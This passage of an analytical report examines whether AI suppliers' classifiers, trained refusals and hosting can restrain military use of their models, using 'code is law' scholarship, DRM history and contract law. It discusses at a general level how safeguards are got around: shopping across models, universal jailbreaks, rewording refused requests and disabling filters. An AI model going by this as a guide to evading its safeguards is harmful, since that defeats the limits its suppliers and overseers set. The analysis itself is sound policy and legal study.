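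Suppose three models each refuse a certain kind of request 90% of the time, independently of one another. A user with access to one of them gets an answer 10% of the time, and a user who can try all three gets one about 27% of the time. If one supplier hasn't trained its model to refuse such requests, the user always gets an answer, however careful the other two suppliers have been.

A supplier with a far better model than its rivals would have more influence, because a customer that switched would get a worse model. Anthropic seems to have had some such advantage. Hegseth told the company in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but three days later he cut it off. By September, Michael claimed that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both. He had every reason to praise the replacements, but the Pentagon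 had clearly decided it could manage without Claude.

Refusals are harder to avoid when every supplier trains its models to make them. OpenAI and its competitors all ban the public from using their models to develop weapons of mass destruction, so a customer would have trouble finding a leading commercial model that would help with a biological weapon. Some models' safeguards are much weaker than others, though. The companies have no comparable shared position on military surveillance. OpenAI prohibits some of it, Google's contract reportedly contains only a "should not", and the terms that xAI accepted are unknown. If ChatGPT refuses an analyst's surveillance request, Grok may therefore fulfil it.

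## Can software act as a rule without a legal rule behind it?

OpenAI expects its safety stack to enforce limits that its contract may not contain. Since the late 1990s, legal scholars have debated whether software can act as a rule in this way, mostly with websites, online shops and copy protection in mind. Few doubt that software can control what people do without a law behind it. They disagree about how closely this control resembles law, when it is a good substitute for law, and how long it lasts once somebody with legal power objects.

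The law professor Joel Reidenberg set out an early version of the idea in *Lex Informatica* (1998), an article on how technology creates rules about information. As Kaminski (2023) reads him, Reidenberg thought technology could regulate people in its own right, through designs made by people and institutions outside the legal system. He disagreed with the many writers at the time who described the internet as a frontier beyond the law's reach, because he thought law grows out of human practices and needs and would follow people online.

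### Four constraints

Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous with the phrase "code is law" in his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He named four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the built environment. *Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) quotes Lessig's example of a neighbour's air-conditioned house left empty for the weekend. The table adds the equivalent constraints for a military user of an AI model.

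| Constraint | The neighbour's house | A military AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Breaking in is trespass | Surveillance statutes and enforceable contract terms |
| Norms | Breaking in is unneighbourly | What fellow officers consider acceptable |
| Market | An air conditioner of your own costs money | The price of the service and the cost of changing supplier |
| Architecture | The door has a lock | Cloud hosting, classifiers and trained refusals |

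Lessig treated software as a kind of architecture, so on his account it can act as a rule without a legal rule behind it. A lock keeps people out whether or not trespass is illegal, and Lessig remarked that law is plainly not the main constraint in a squash court. Law and norms impose penalties after a break-in, while a lock or a price applies beforehand.

Lessig wanted to study law, norms, markets and architecture together, partly to see when one could substitute for another. OpenAI's arrangement is such a substitution, because architecture supplies limits that the published contract terms state weakly or not at all.

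Law can also depend on architecture. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) pointed out that a ban on selling adult material to children achieves much less online than in a shop, because children can hide their age more easily online. Anthropic's usage policy for Claude Gov has a similar weakness, since Anthropic can't see who is asking for what.

Some lawyers object to the slogan "code is law". In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Code Is Law, Or Is It?*, the law professor Orin Kerr argued that if everything that regulates behaviour is law, then physics and fear are law too. Grimmelmann also thought the phrase was a misleading way of saying that code is architecture. They are right that "law" is the wrong word, and the difference matters for OpenAI's red lines. A legal rule defines what people owe each other, so a lawyer can argue about whether someone broke it, whereas a filter only determines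 whether a request succeeds.

### How software differs from a wall

Grimmelmann accepted Lessig's view that software regulates but thought software too different from walls and locks to count as architecture. Like a wall, a program works without anyone's further involvement, and it prevents an act that a court could only punish afterwards. But programmers can draw far finer distinctions than any builder could. He imagined a virtual drinks machine that gives away its whole stock to a customer who pays a dime and quickly presses a button three times, but only during one five-minute period each month.

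This precision can make software hard to understand. Grimmelmann's example was the chess computer Deep Blue, whose own programmers could not explain its moves. Users usually know even less, because they see only which actions the program allows or blocks. An officer whose request fails may not know whether a classifier stopped it, the model refused it or the connection dropped, or which organisation to complain to.

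Software in 2005 explained its decisions poorly, while today's models can give a fluent reason for a refusal. But Grimmelmann also observed that an explanation's value depends on whether anyone can verify it, and the officer usually can't.

People can often ignore a legal rule when everybody involved prefers to. Grimmelmann described whalers who used custom to decide which ship owned a harpooned whale, and courts intervened only if somebody sued. A program, by contrast, applies its rules in every case. If a training exercise only simulated surveillance of Americans, a supplier and a military unit could agree to ignore the usage policy, but a classifier would keep blocking the exercise until someone changed its settings.

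Software can also fail all at once. Grimmelmann noted that changing a single bit can break a working program, and that an attacker learns within milliseconds whether a trick works. Testing a legal loophole can take years, and a judge who notices it may close it. A universal jailbreak is this kind of sudden failure, and it lasts until the supplier finds and fixes it, whereas the supplier can still enforce a contract term after a breach.

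Grimmelmann concluded that software regulates well when a problem needs little discretion or openness, when errors are easy to correct, and when a failure would do little harm. Online auctions met these conditions, but copy protection, the debate's main example, had problems with several of them.

OpenAI's decision not to supply models for edge devices meets these criteria fairly well. The rule is simple enough for the customer to understand, and users can't get around it with a prompt, because a prompt can't move a model from a data centre onto a drone. A classifier for forbidden surveillance meets the criteria badly, because the cases are hard to judge and users can't see the reasons for its decisions. A mistake could hold up a military operation or let a forbidden programme continue.

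### Turning "appropriate human oversight" into code

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles cases in advance. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, requires someone to judge each case. Google's reported contract uses a standard when it refers to autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

Grimmelmann argued that software can apply only rules, because the programmer has to decide beforehand which facts count. A defendant can tell a judge about circumstances the lawmakers never considered, but nobody can explain such circumstances to a program that has already blocked a request.

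Suppose a supplier tried to enforce Google's phrase by making an officer press a button to approve each target. An officer who approved 40 targets in a minute would meet the program's requirement, though few people would call that appropriate oversight. If a ship's commander studied the situation carefully and authorised a defence system to shoot down any incoming missile, the program would block the system because each target lacked separate approval, even though the commander's oversight might have been appropriate. The supplier could add a minimum time for each target and an exception for missile defence, but each of these rules would also give the wrong result in some cases.

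Language models have made part of this argument out of date. Anthropic trains its classifiers from categories written in plain English, and it trains Claude to use judgement. If someone describes the officer with the button to a capable model, it can give a sensible opinion on whether the oversight was appropriate, even though no programmer has defined "appropriate".

Grimmelmann pointed out that software that prevents an act must decide using the information available at that moment, while a court can wait for evidence. Even a model that understood Google's phrase perfectly would still lack facts, because it would have to answer before any human reviewed its target list.

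Using judgement also makes software less predictable, as the Pentagon complained about Claude, and consistency is one of the main reasons to prefer rules. A supplier will struggle to make a safeguard both more flexible and easier to predict.

### What is lost when a term becomes a mechanism

The law professor Margaret Jane Radin thought it was a mistake to see a technical limit as a contract term that nobody can break. In *Regulation by Contract, Regulation by Machine*, Radin (2004) considered how firms could change who controls information through standard contracts imposed on large numbers of customers and through DRM, the technical locks on digital works. She asked whether a legislature that approves such locks is revising intellectual property law or helping firms to undermine it.

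In the companion paper, *Regime Change in Intellectual Property*, Radin (2004) compared a contract that forbids copying with a program that makes copying impossible. She drew a second comparison between a term that ends a software licence if the user copies the software and a program that erases the software. Radin argued that the programs are not contracts, even if they appear to enforce the same terms more effectively, because they take away the user's ability to break the terms and face the consequences.

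That ability has legitimate uses. Lawyers call a breach of contract "efficient" when the side that breaks the contract gains more than the other side loses, so it can pay compensation and still come out ahead. Copyright law also lets people copy a work without permission and defend the copying in court as fair use. Radin called these options "safety-valves" and warned that a technical lock can remove all of them. Stanford CIS's *Class notes* (2004), taken by a listener at one of her talks, compare such a lock to "an infallible injunction controlled by one party". An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and someone subject to a normal one can ask a judge to lift it.

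Suppose a commander needs a model during an attack on a US base, for a purpose the supplier forbids. If the limit exists only in a usage policy, the commander can go ahead, and the Pentagon can argue with the supplier afterwards. If a classifier blocks the request, no court could lift the block in time. A technical limit can therefore take more control away from a customer than a contract term with the same scope. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's contractual limits and then accepted OpenAI, which has greater power to stop it in an emergency if OpenAI has described its safety stack accurately.

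A supplier could make room for exceptions again by adding an override that requires a named officer to record a reason for proceeding and sends the supplier an alert. The override would remove most of the protection against a single unlawful strike. It would weaken a limit on mass surveillance less, because a programme that runs for months would produce many overrides, and the supplier could act on them while the programme was still under way. On a classified network, though, the Pentagon would have to let the alerts reach the supplier.

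### Who agreed to the software, and who can appeal?

Another objection concerns legitimacy. Tien, in *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms*, observed that people ordinarily think about a law when deciding what to do, and that other people must decide to enforce it. Regulation by design changes the setting in which people act, which they may not notice. Grimmelmann gave the example of media players that won't save a streamed film. Viewers may assume the feature is just missing, when someone left it out to protect copyright holders.

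Grimmelmann had earlier judged software by the conditions that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller said any system of rules must meet to deserve obedience. According to the passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Is software better law than law?* (2004), software did better than law on prospectivity (applying only to future conduct), consistency and not demanding the impossible, but worse on publicity and comprehensibility.

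AI safeguards would probably work less well as rules than the software Grimmelmann had in mind. A supplier has good reason to keep its classifiers' exact thresholds secret, since publishing them would help people evade the classifiers. Consistency is no longer a clear advantage either, because a model may refuse a question and then answer it when it is reworded.

One reply is that the customer consented. If the Pentagon knew when it signed that OpenAI would run its own filters, it can hardly complain that OpenAI imposed them. Radin (2000) described the traditional picture of a contract as a meeting of minds, or at least a voluntary act, though she called these terms "fuzzy and contested". She later criticized mainly standard terms that consumers cannot negotiate. The Pentagon, by contrast, has lawyers, bargains over its contracts and can choose among several AI companies. Radin thought consent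 was less of a problem where customers understood the terms and could move to a competitor.

The reply works best for limits that the customer could see at signing, such as cloud-only hosting. It is weaker for a classifier that changes later. Suppose OpenAI retrained a filter six months into the contract, and it began blocking a type of targeting request that the system used to answer. The Pentagon would have agreed to that change only in the sense that a consumer agrees to terms that a company may change at any time. The Pentagon could also point to the clause allowing all lawful purposes and argue that it had agreed to the opposite.

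A supplier could strengthen its position by giving notice of changes, letting the customer test them, and appointing someone to hear appeals. The Pentagon tests each new Claude Gov model, which makes its consent to that model fairly convincing, but only because it can reject the model.

Consent between the supplier and the Pentagon doesn't cover everyone the limit affects. Radin similarly argued that when most people agree to give up control of their data, the minority who object may lose any practical way to protect theirs. The Americans whose phone records an analyst searches have signed nothing with OpenAI. They would presumably welcome a filter against mass surveillance, but they can't find out whether it works, and nobody has to tell them if OpenAI relaxes it.

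### When the user is the state

In this case a company is writing software to restrain a government, whereas writers on code as law usually imagine a company or a government controlling users who have little power. The Pentagon may be able to inspect the classifier, change its settings and renegotiate the contract. An individual analyst can't do any of these things, and so is still in much the same position as an ordinary user.

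A technical limit is therefore likely to work better against a disobedient analyst than against official policy. The Pentagon has reason to keep the filter running and share the alerts if it also opposes a use, but it can look for a way to remove the filter if it wants that use.

Wu (2003) argued in *When Code Isn't Law* that code can reduce a law's effect as well as serve the function of a law. He compared the programmer to a tax lawyer who looks for gaps between what a law is meant to achieve and what it actually covers. The programmer can't rewrite the law but can design behaviour that falls within those gaps.

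Wu used speeding as an example to explain when people use such methods. A driver would gain $50 by driving at 80 miles an hour where the limit is 55. The fine is $500 and the chance of being caught is 20%, so the expected fine is $100 and the driver obeys the limit. A $40 radar detector that always worked would reduce the expected fine to zero, so the driver would buy it, speed and come out $10 ahead.

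Drivers could also campaign to repeal the speed limit. If the campaign cost $100,000, no driver would pay for it alone, but 100,000 drivers could pay $1 each and gain $5 million between them. Large, scattered groups rarely organise this, so Wu expected them to avoid laws they dislike, whereas he expected organised groups to get such laws changed.

In Wu's model, if a way around a rule always works, the size of the punishment doesn't matter. People obey only if getting around the rule takes more effort or money than it is worth. A technical limit without a contract term behind it may carry no punishment, so its strength depends on how hard it is for the customer to get around. For an analyst with several models on the same platform, that may take only a few seconds of copying and pasting.

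Like Wu's tax lawyer, OpenAI may be able to use a gap in the rules. A contract can allow the Pentagon to use a model for every lawful purpose without clearly requiring the model to answer every lawful request. If OpenAI's contract leaves that gap, the safety stack can refuse some lawful requests without clearly breaching the contract. But the any-lawful-use clause would remain in place, and the Pentagon could insist on closing the gap in the next negotiation.

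Wu expected the people who benefit from a law to respond when others find a way around it, especially if they are well organised. The government, which benefits from the any-lawful-use clause, is very well organised, and its contract terms in 2026 did address ways around the clause. The General Services Administration's March draft banned refusals based on a supplier's own policies, and Google's reported agreement requires it to help adjust its filters on request.

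The state can also act through law. *Climbing the Walls of Your Electronic Cage* (Hetcher, 2000) recounts that Lessig called software "West Coast code" and the statutes that Congress passes "East Coast code". Much of Lessig's book was about how governments and businesses could regulate people by first regulating the software they used. A government that dislikes a supplier's filter could likewise regulate the company that writes it, using powers that no ordinary customer has. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic is an example, and it is one reason the Pentagon's objection to a supplier's "veto" carries more weight than a consumer's complaint would.

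But the government can meet resistance when it uses those powers, and it doesn't always succeed. A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in March, although the appeals court later sided with the Pentagon in the parallel case. The General Services Administration dropped its ban on refusals after AI companies and other contractors objected. In Wu's terms, the suppliers are also an organised group, and they can lobby and sue to keep control of their safeguards.

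## What does the history of copy protection show?

For decades, film studios, record companies and game publishers have used software called digital rights management (DRM) to limit what customers do with works they have paid for. Millions of customers have wanted to get past DRM, so there is far more evidence about it than about safeguards on military AI.

The basic weakness of DRM is that it gives the key to the person it is meant to restrict. Ordinary encryption protects a message between two people who trust each other, and an eavesdropper can't read it because only those two have the key. With a film on a disc, the buyer is both the intended viewer and the person the studio wants to stop from copying it. The buyer's player needs the key to play the film, so the studio can only try to hide the key from the buyer.

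A customer who uses an AI model on the supplier's server never receives the model, so the supplier doesn't have to hide anything on the customer's machine. But a customer who receives the model's weights is in much the same position as the owner of a DVD.

### Why one skilled buyer is enough

Biddle, England and colleagues (2002) explained in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* why copy protection fails even though most buyers could never find a hidden key. The four engineers worked at Microsoft but gave their own opinions, and they presented the paper at a workshop on DRM, according to the news report *Microsoft examines the Darknet*. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copied works, from websites to discs passed between friends.

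"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" argues from three premises. The first is that some buyers of any widely distributed work will get it in a form they can copy. A few of the millions of buyers will be experts who can defeat the lock, or somebody will leak the work before the seller locks it. The second is that people copy works that interest them if they can. The third is that fast connections link these people to one another.

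So a lock has to withstand the most skilled buyer, because everyone else can get a copy from that person. If one buyer in a million can defeat the lock on a film, and the film sells five million copies (both figures are invented), the chance that no buyer can defeat it is less than 1%.

Some locks also fail for every copy at once. Biddle and colleagues called this "break once, break everywhere" and wrote that most commercial DRM systems had the problem. Sellers responded by building systems they could update after a break, but an update can't retrieve copies that people have already shared.

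How much a leak matters depends on how fast copies spread. Biddle and colleagues argued that even sophisticated DRM would be useless if sharing were instantaneous, while weak protection would work well if copies never left small, isolated groups of friends. Lawsuits could slow the spread by removing a central service. Napster depended on a central index to let people find songs on one another's computers. After courts ordered it to block copyrighted songs, its library shrank and its users left. Biddle and colleagues expected friends to keep sharing anyway.

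The paper limits its argument to goods sold to thousands or millions of nearly anonymous people, and expressly excludes military secrets. Its premises fit a classified AI model poorly, because few people can access the weights and the networks are often isolated. The paper therefore gives little reason to expect that a military model will leak to the public.

Hardly any ordinary DVD owners could defeat the copy protection themselves, so they depended on sharing through a darknet. The Pentagon doesn't need one because it can hire people who know how to modify a model. If they succeed once, every office in the department can use the result.

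The paper is more reassuring to suppliers about individual employees. Biddle and colleagues thought goods sold to companies were at less risk, since most companies try to obey the law and police their own networks. A military command that wants its staff to respect a limit can also police its network.

### Discs, songs and games

The film industry developed an encryption system for DVDs in 1996 and began selling the discs in 1997. Its contracts also required DVD player manufacturers to keep their keys secret. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online produced DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. Johansen seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on a computer running Linux, which had no licensed player. Duke Law's *Anti-Circumvention*, a casebook chapter, covers these events and the court ruling that followed.

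Hundreds of websites had posted DeCSS by the end of the year. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, and some sites complied. In January 2000, the studios sued Eric Corley, who had published the program on his hacker magazine's website. The trial court, in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), prohibited him from posting it or knowingly linking to it. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001).

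The studios had won, but the program was still available worldwide, and people had printed its code on T-shirts. Even so, Biddle and colleagues wrote in 2002 that DVDs had succeeded beyond the industry's "wildest expectations". Copying a whole film was still slow at the time, and renting one cost only a few dollars.

Record companies had a harder time, because they had sold music on unprotected CDs since the 1980s. In 2005 Sony BMG, one of the four largest, tried to protect its CDs with software that installed itself on customers' Windows computers and hid its files. The security researcher Mark Russinovich exposed the software on 31 October. Within weeks, other people were using it to hide malware, and Sony BMG recalled the discs. To enforce copy protection on customers' computers, the company had taken some control away from the owners and made the machines less secure.

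The industry then gave up locks on the songs it sold. In February 2007 Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, wrote in an open letter that record companies had sold more than 20 billion songs on unprotected CDs the year before, and fewer than two billion protected songs online. The locks restricted people who paid for downloads but left most of the music open to copying. EMI agreed that spring to sell unprotected songs through Apple's store, and in January 2009 Apple announced that the other three large record companies would do the same.

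Biddle and colleagues argued that a copy-protected song is less attractive than a pirated copy because the buyer can do less with it, so a seller would probably make more money without the protection. Sellers later removed the protection themselves, without anyone having to break it, because customers had a better alternative.

Computer games provide the best measurements of what copy protection is worth. Many publishers protect PC games with Denuvo, a program designed to prevent tampering. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam between September 2014 and December 2022, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024).

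Volckmann estimated what each crack cost the publisher by using what he called "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", in a passage quoted by TweakTown. A simple comparison of cracked and uncracked games could mislead if hackers targeted the most popular games first, but he found that neither price nor user ratings explained which games were cracked soonest, according to heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*.

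| When hackers defeated the protection | Estimated loss of the game's total revenue |
|---|---|
| In the first week | About 20% |
| After six weeks | About 5% |
| After twelve weeks | Close to zero |

These are estimates, because publishers rarely release sales figures. Volckmann used player counts and user reviews instead, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* noted. Slashdot reports an average loss of 19%, while heise online reports an average of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks.

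Denuvo's protection was often temporary but still valuable, because a game earns most of its money soon after release. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove it after twelve weeks at little cost. A limit on surveillance needs to hold indefinitely. A safeguard that delays a five-year programme by three months prevents very little of it. Delay matters more for an urgent operation, where even a day may be decisive.

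Denuvo's position has since worsened. In *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, McNally (2026) recalled a long period when only Denuvo could stop big new games from reaching piracy sites within minutes of release. At the end of 2025, pirates found a general way to bypass the protection. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) explained that some players were afraid to use this method on their own computers, so demand for cracked versions of individual games continued.

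On 14 September 2026, Denuvo sued an unidentified person known as voices38 in a California federal court over cracks for 26 games. It asked for damages and an order covering all past, present and future games. Voices38 replied online that "everything will continue as normal", and had already released more cracks since Denuvo compiled its list.

Two weeks later, TweakTown (2026) reported that the group behind the general bypass had disbanded and that one member had cited the threat of legal action. If that was the real reason, the law stopped a group that the software could no longer stop. The threat worked only on people who feared being identified and sued, and voices38 apparently did not.

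### Why Congress protected the locks

In 1998, a year before DeCSS appeared, Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Lawmakers worried that digital copying was so easy that ordinary enforcement couldn't keep up, and that copyright owners would hesitate to put their works online. They expected owners to encrypt their works and other people to try to break it. The act therefore added legal penalties for breaking the encryption, in section 1201 of the copyright statute.

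Section 1201 prohibits three things. The first is breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. The second is supplying tools for doing so, which is the prohibition Corley violated. The third is supplying tools for defeating locks that let customers use a work but stop them from copying it or otherwise infringing the owner's rights. Targeting toolmakers made sense because, as Biddle and colleagues noted, most people can only get past a lock with somebody else's help.

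A lock doesn't have to be strong to qualify as an "effective" control under the statute. Corley's side argued that the DVD encryption was not effective because a teenager had broken it so easily, but the trial court rejected this. In *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2004), the Sixth Circuit later reasoned that if the statute protected only impenetrable locks, it "would apply only when it is not needed".

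The law can also support a lock that blocks lawful uses. Corley's lawyers objected that DVD encryption prevented copying that counts as fair use. The court replied that people could still quote a film's script or record the screen with a camcorder. It held that nobody had a right to copy a film by the most convenient method.

This might encourage an AI supplier, because OpenAI also wants its safeguards to stop some uses that the law permits. But the studios' encryption protected films they held the copyright to. Two 2004 rulings dealt with companies whose locks protected something else.

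### Garage doors and printer cartridges

Chamberlain made garage door openers containing copyrighted software that changed the signal needed to open the door. Its competitor Skylink sold a universal remote control that worked with them. Chamberlain sued under section 1201 and argued that the remote got around a lock on its software.

The district court ruled against Chamberlain without a trial, partly because the company had not clearly told customers to avoid other companies' remotes. The court found that homeowners could reasonably expect to replace a lost remote with a rival's product, so they had permission to use one (Stanford CIS, 2003).

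The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that hears patent disputes, upheld the result in August 2004. It held that section 1201 gives copyright owners new grounds for suing but no new property right (quoted in Patently-O, 2004). A company that sues must show a "reasonable relationship" between bypassing the lock and a right that copyright law protects, and opening your own garage door doesn't infringe any copyright. The court worried that without this requirement, a manufacturer could add trivial encryption to a product and stop customers from using it with competitors' accessories.

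The printer manufacturer Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them. It enforced this contract with a chip that made the printer reject cartridges Lexmark had not refilled. Static Control Components sold a replacement chip that let refilled cartridges work, and a trial court ordered the company to stop selling it.

In October 2004 the Sixth Circuit cancelled that order. The lock controlled whether the printer would print, but it did not control access to the software inside, which anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could read. The judges compared it to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none. They found no sign that Congress wanted to punish people for getting around a lock that only stops customers from using consumer goods.

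The ruling concerned only a preliminary order and left the rest of the case open. In a separate opinion, Judge Gilbert Merritt went further, arguing that section 1201 should apply only to people who break a lock to pirate a copyrighted work. He warned that otherwise a car manufacturer could put chips in its vehicles to control the whole market for spare parts.

Lexmark had a legal interest in its customers' promise, but section 1201 protects copyrighted works, not promises. A company in that position has to sue the customer who broke the agreement. OpenAI would have less to sue over if its contract permits the use that its filter blocks.

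Suppose the Pentagon got around one of OpenAI's filters and had a model rank possible targets. OpenAI would object to how the military used the answer, which has no obvious connection to copyright, so section 1201 would probably not help under the Federal Circuit's test. OpenAI might do better in its home state of California, where a different appeals court declined to require such a connection in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), but it would still have to show that the filter controlled access to a copyrighted work. The statute also has an exception for some government activities.

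Section 1201 prohibits a person from bypassing an access lock only if they act "without the authority of the copyright owner". The Pentagon could argue that a clause allowing every lawful purpose gave it that authority. Corley similarly argued that anyone who buys a DVD has permission to watch it. The court answered that permission to watch a film is different from permission to decrypt it, and OpenAI could draw the same distinction between using a model and removing its filter.

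Both courts refused to penalise a competitor for getting past a lock, but Chamberlain and Lexmark could keep their locks and try to improve them. A company can therefore keep a technical limit that has no legal right behind it, but the limit has to withstand every attempt to defeat it, with no help from section 1201.

### What changes when the supplier keeps the model

Hosting improves a supplier's chances in that contest because the customer has no locked copy to try to unlock. The table compares four products by what the customer receives.

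| Product | What the customer holds | What one successful break gives | Can the supplier undo the break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | The locked film and a player that can unlock it | An unlocked film that people can share indefinitely | No, though it can change later discs |
| Streamed film | The film while it plays | A copy of that film | It can close the account and fix the service, but the copy remains |
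| AI model on the supplier's server | The answers | Forbidden answers until the supplier fixes the weakness | Yes for future requests, if it learns of the break |
| AI weights on the customer's machine | The whole model | Unrestricted use for as long as the customer likes | No |

Streaming falls between the disc and the hosted model. The service keeps its library and can shut out a subscriber, but each film still has to reach the viewer's screen. The Sixth Circuit mentioned streaming as an example of a lock that lets people watch a work but stops them from keeping a permanent copy. A viewer who defeats the lock gets a complete copy of the film, which can be shared like a copied DVD.

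An AI model's answers also leave the supplier's control. If a model produces a list of targets, the officer who asked for it can save the list, forward it or feed it into other software, and the supplier can't retrieve it with a later update. But to get a new list when new surveillance reports arrive, the officer has to send another request through the supplier's safeguards. The customer could try to train its own model on thousands of saved answers, but that would take much more skill and effort than copying a film.

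Biddle and colleagues noticed a similar advantage in satellite and cable television. The companies changed their broadcast keys every few seconds, so a stolen key soon became useless. Cable companies were safer than satellite companies because they could give different customers different keys more cheaply. An AI supplier can go further and treat every account separately, so a weakness it finds in one account need not stay open in the others.

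Biddle and colleagues also compared two ways of marking films and songs. With watermarking, every player would look for a hidden mark and refuse to play unauthorised copies. They expected this to fail because millions of customers' machines would contain the detector. With fingerprinting, the seller gives each copy a different mark, which identifies the buyer if the copy turns up elsewhere. Fingerprinting has fewer technical problems because the seller keeps the detector to itself. The same reasoning favours filters and logs that an AI supplier runs itself over any that it installs on the customer's equipment.

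To repair a break, though, the supplier must know about it and be able to change the system. Anthropic can do both on its commercial service. It can do neither by itself on Claude Gov, because it can't see the prompts and the Pentagon decides whether to accept a new model. Although Claude Gov runs in the cloud, for Anthropic it is closer to a DVD than to a streaming service. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to streaming, or better, if OpenAI can see what its classifiers detect and update them without long delays on a classified network.

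Record companies removed copy protection from their music because customers preferred music without it. A supplier that hosts its own model is still exposed to the same kind of pressure. The Pentagon can move work from OpenAI to a competitor whose model refuses less, and as a single very large buyer it can also ask OpenAI directly to make its model refuse less.

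## May a supplier block a use that the contract permits?

A supplier's filter may block a lawful request even though the contract allows every lawful purpose. Whether that breaks the contract depends on what the supplier promised. No court appears to have decided this for an AI model. The closest cases involve software companies that shut off a customer's program, and most date from around 1990.

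### Permission or promise

The owner of a program's copyright can stop other people from copying it, and a licence is basically an agreement not to do so. A copyright owner is free to license some uses and exclude others, as Nimmer, Brown and Frischling (1999) wrote in *The Metamorphosis of Contract into Expand*. A supplier that accepts an any-lawful-use clause gives up that freedom for lawful uses. On this reading, it can't object if the Pentagon uses the model to rank targets, but it hasn't promised that the model will do the ranking.

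The Pentagon could reply that it isn't paying an AI company just to avoid a copyright lawsuit. This argument is stronger when the supplier hosts the model. A customer that installs software makes a copy and needs permission for it, but a customer that sends requests to someone else's server is mainly buying answers. On this view, a supplier that permits a use and then blocks it has broken its word, as a hotel would if it told guests they could use the pool all night and then locked it at ten.

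The rest of the contract would usually show whether the supplier has only permitted a use or has also promised that the system will help with it. A sentence about what the customer "may" do looks like permission, but if a statement of work lists target analysis among the tasks, that looks like a promise, and a supplier that blocked such requests would have a much weaker defence.

GSA's March draft for civilian agencies suggests that its drafters distinguished permission to use a system from a requirement that the system answer. The licence included a right to "receive Data Outputs", yet they added a separate ban on policy-based refusals. That ban would be redundant if the licence already required the system to answer, and courts prefer readings that give every sentence some effect. This is only modest evidence, because lawyers often repeat themselves to be safe.

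Courts sometimes resolve an unclear term against the side that wrote it. The Pentagon demanded the any-lawful-use wording, so this rule might work against it if the meaning is unclear. But judges treat the rule as a last resort and rarely apply it to wording that both sides negotiated. A federal contractor that notices an obvious gap before signing is also supposed to ask about it.

### Control of the safeguards, and good faith

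A clause that reserves control of the safeguards would help the supplier most. Courts try to read a contract as a whole and usually let a specific term qualify a general one. If a contract allowed all lawful purposes but also gave the supplier "full discretion" over its safety stack, the Pentagon could therefore ask for anything lawful, and the supplier could decline some of it. OpenAI describes its agreement this way, though it hasn't published a clause that grants the discretion.

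American law reads a duty of good faith into every contract, which limits even full discretion. In *Centex v. United States* (2005), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most federal contract disputes, held that neither side may destroy the other's reasonable expectations about the benefits of the deal. In *Precision Pine v. United States* (2010), it held that the duty can't create obligations that conflict with the contract's terms.

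OpenAI published its red lines the day after signing, so the Pentagon could hardly claim surprise if a filter blocked requests that seemed to cross them. The Pentagon would have a stronger complaint if OpenAI tightened the filter during a price negotiation and loosened it once the Pentagon agreed to pay more. A filter that blocked half of all military requests would also be hard to defend, because OpenAI's promise to supply the model would mean little if it could refuse almost any request.

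The duty helps the Pentagon less when the contract has no reservation clause. The Pentagon would still have to show that it reasonably expected the model to answer this sort of request, which would be difficult if the model had refused such requests in the supplier's demonstration before signing.

### Warranties and the order of precedence

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, adds promises to a contract even if the parties never discussed them. Goods must be fit for their ordinary purposes. If the seller knows the buyer's particular purpose and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's expertise, the goods must also suit that purpose. OpenAI's engineers work inside the military and presumably learn its purposes in some detail.

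These warranties probably do not cover a hosted model. Courts have disagreed about whether even custom software is a "good" or a service outside the UCC, according to FindLaw's *Performance Warranties in Computer Contracts*. A model that stays on the supplier's servers looks more like a service.

A private supplier can also disclaim the warranties. In *American Computer v. Jack Farrell Implement Co* (1991), a federal district court ruling in Minnesota, two farm equipment dealers complained that their computer systems performed badly. The supplier, ADP, had excluded all implied warranties in capital letters on the back of the contract, and a bold notice above the signature line directed the dealers to read that side. The court enforced the exclusion, along with a term that ruled out compensation for indirect losses such as lost business.

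Federal purchasing terms are more favorable to the customer. The government's standard conditions for commercial products have long included an express warranty that what the contractor delivers is merchantable and fit for "the particular purpose described in this contract". A clause that allows every lawful purpose doesn't describe a particular one, so the Pentagon would have a stronger warranty claim if it could rely on a statement of work that mentioned targeting.

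The same standard conditions rank the parts of a contract in case they conflict. The schedule of supplies and services comes first, and a supplier's software licence comes several places lower. GSA's March draft used this ranking by declaring the AI clause part of the schedule, so that the clause would prevail over any commercial terms the supplier attached. If a supplier reserved control of its filters only in its online terms of service, a ban on refusals in the schedule would override those terms.

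But a ranking matters only if two terms conflict. If the higher-ranked term merely permits all lawful uses, a supplier can argue that its power to run filters is consistent with that term. The classified agreements also may not follow the standard ranking. The 2025 prototype deals that OpenAI later expanded were "other transactions", a form of agreement mostly exempt from the ordinary purchasing rules, so any order of precedence would depend on what the parties wrote.

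### When suppliers switched off their customers' software

Some software suppliers have tried to collect debts by disabling their customers' programs. Using code to stop a customer without first going to court is called electronic self-help. American courts have allowed it in some cases and punished it in others.

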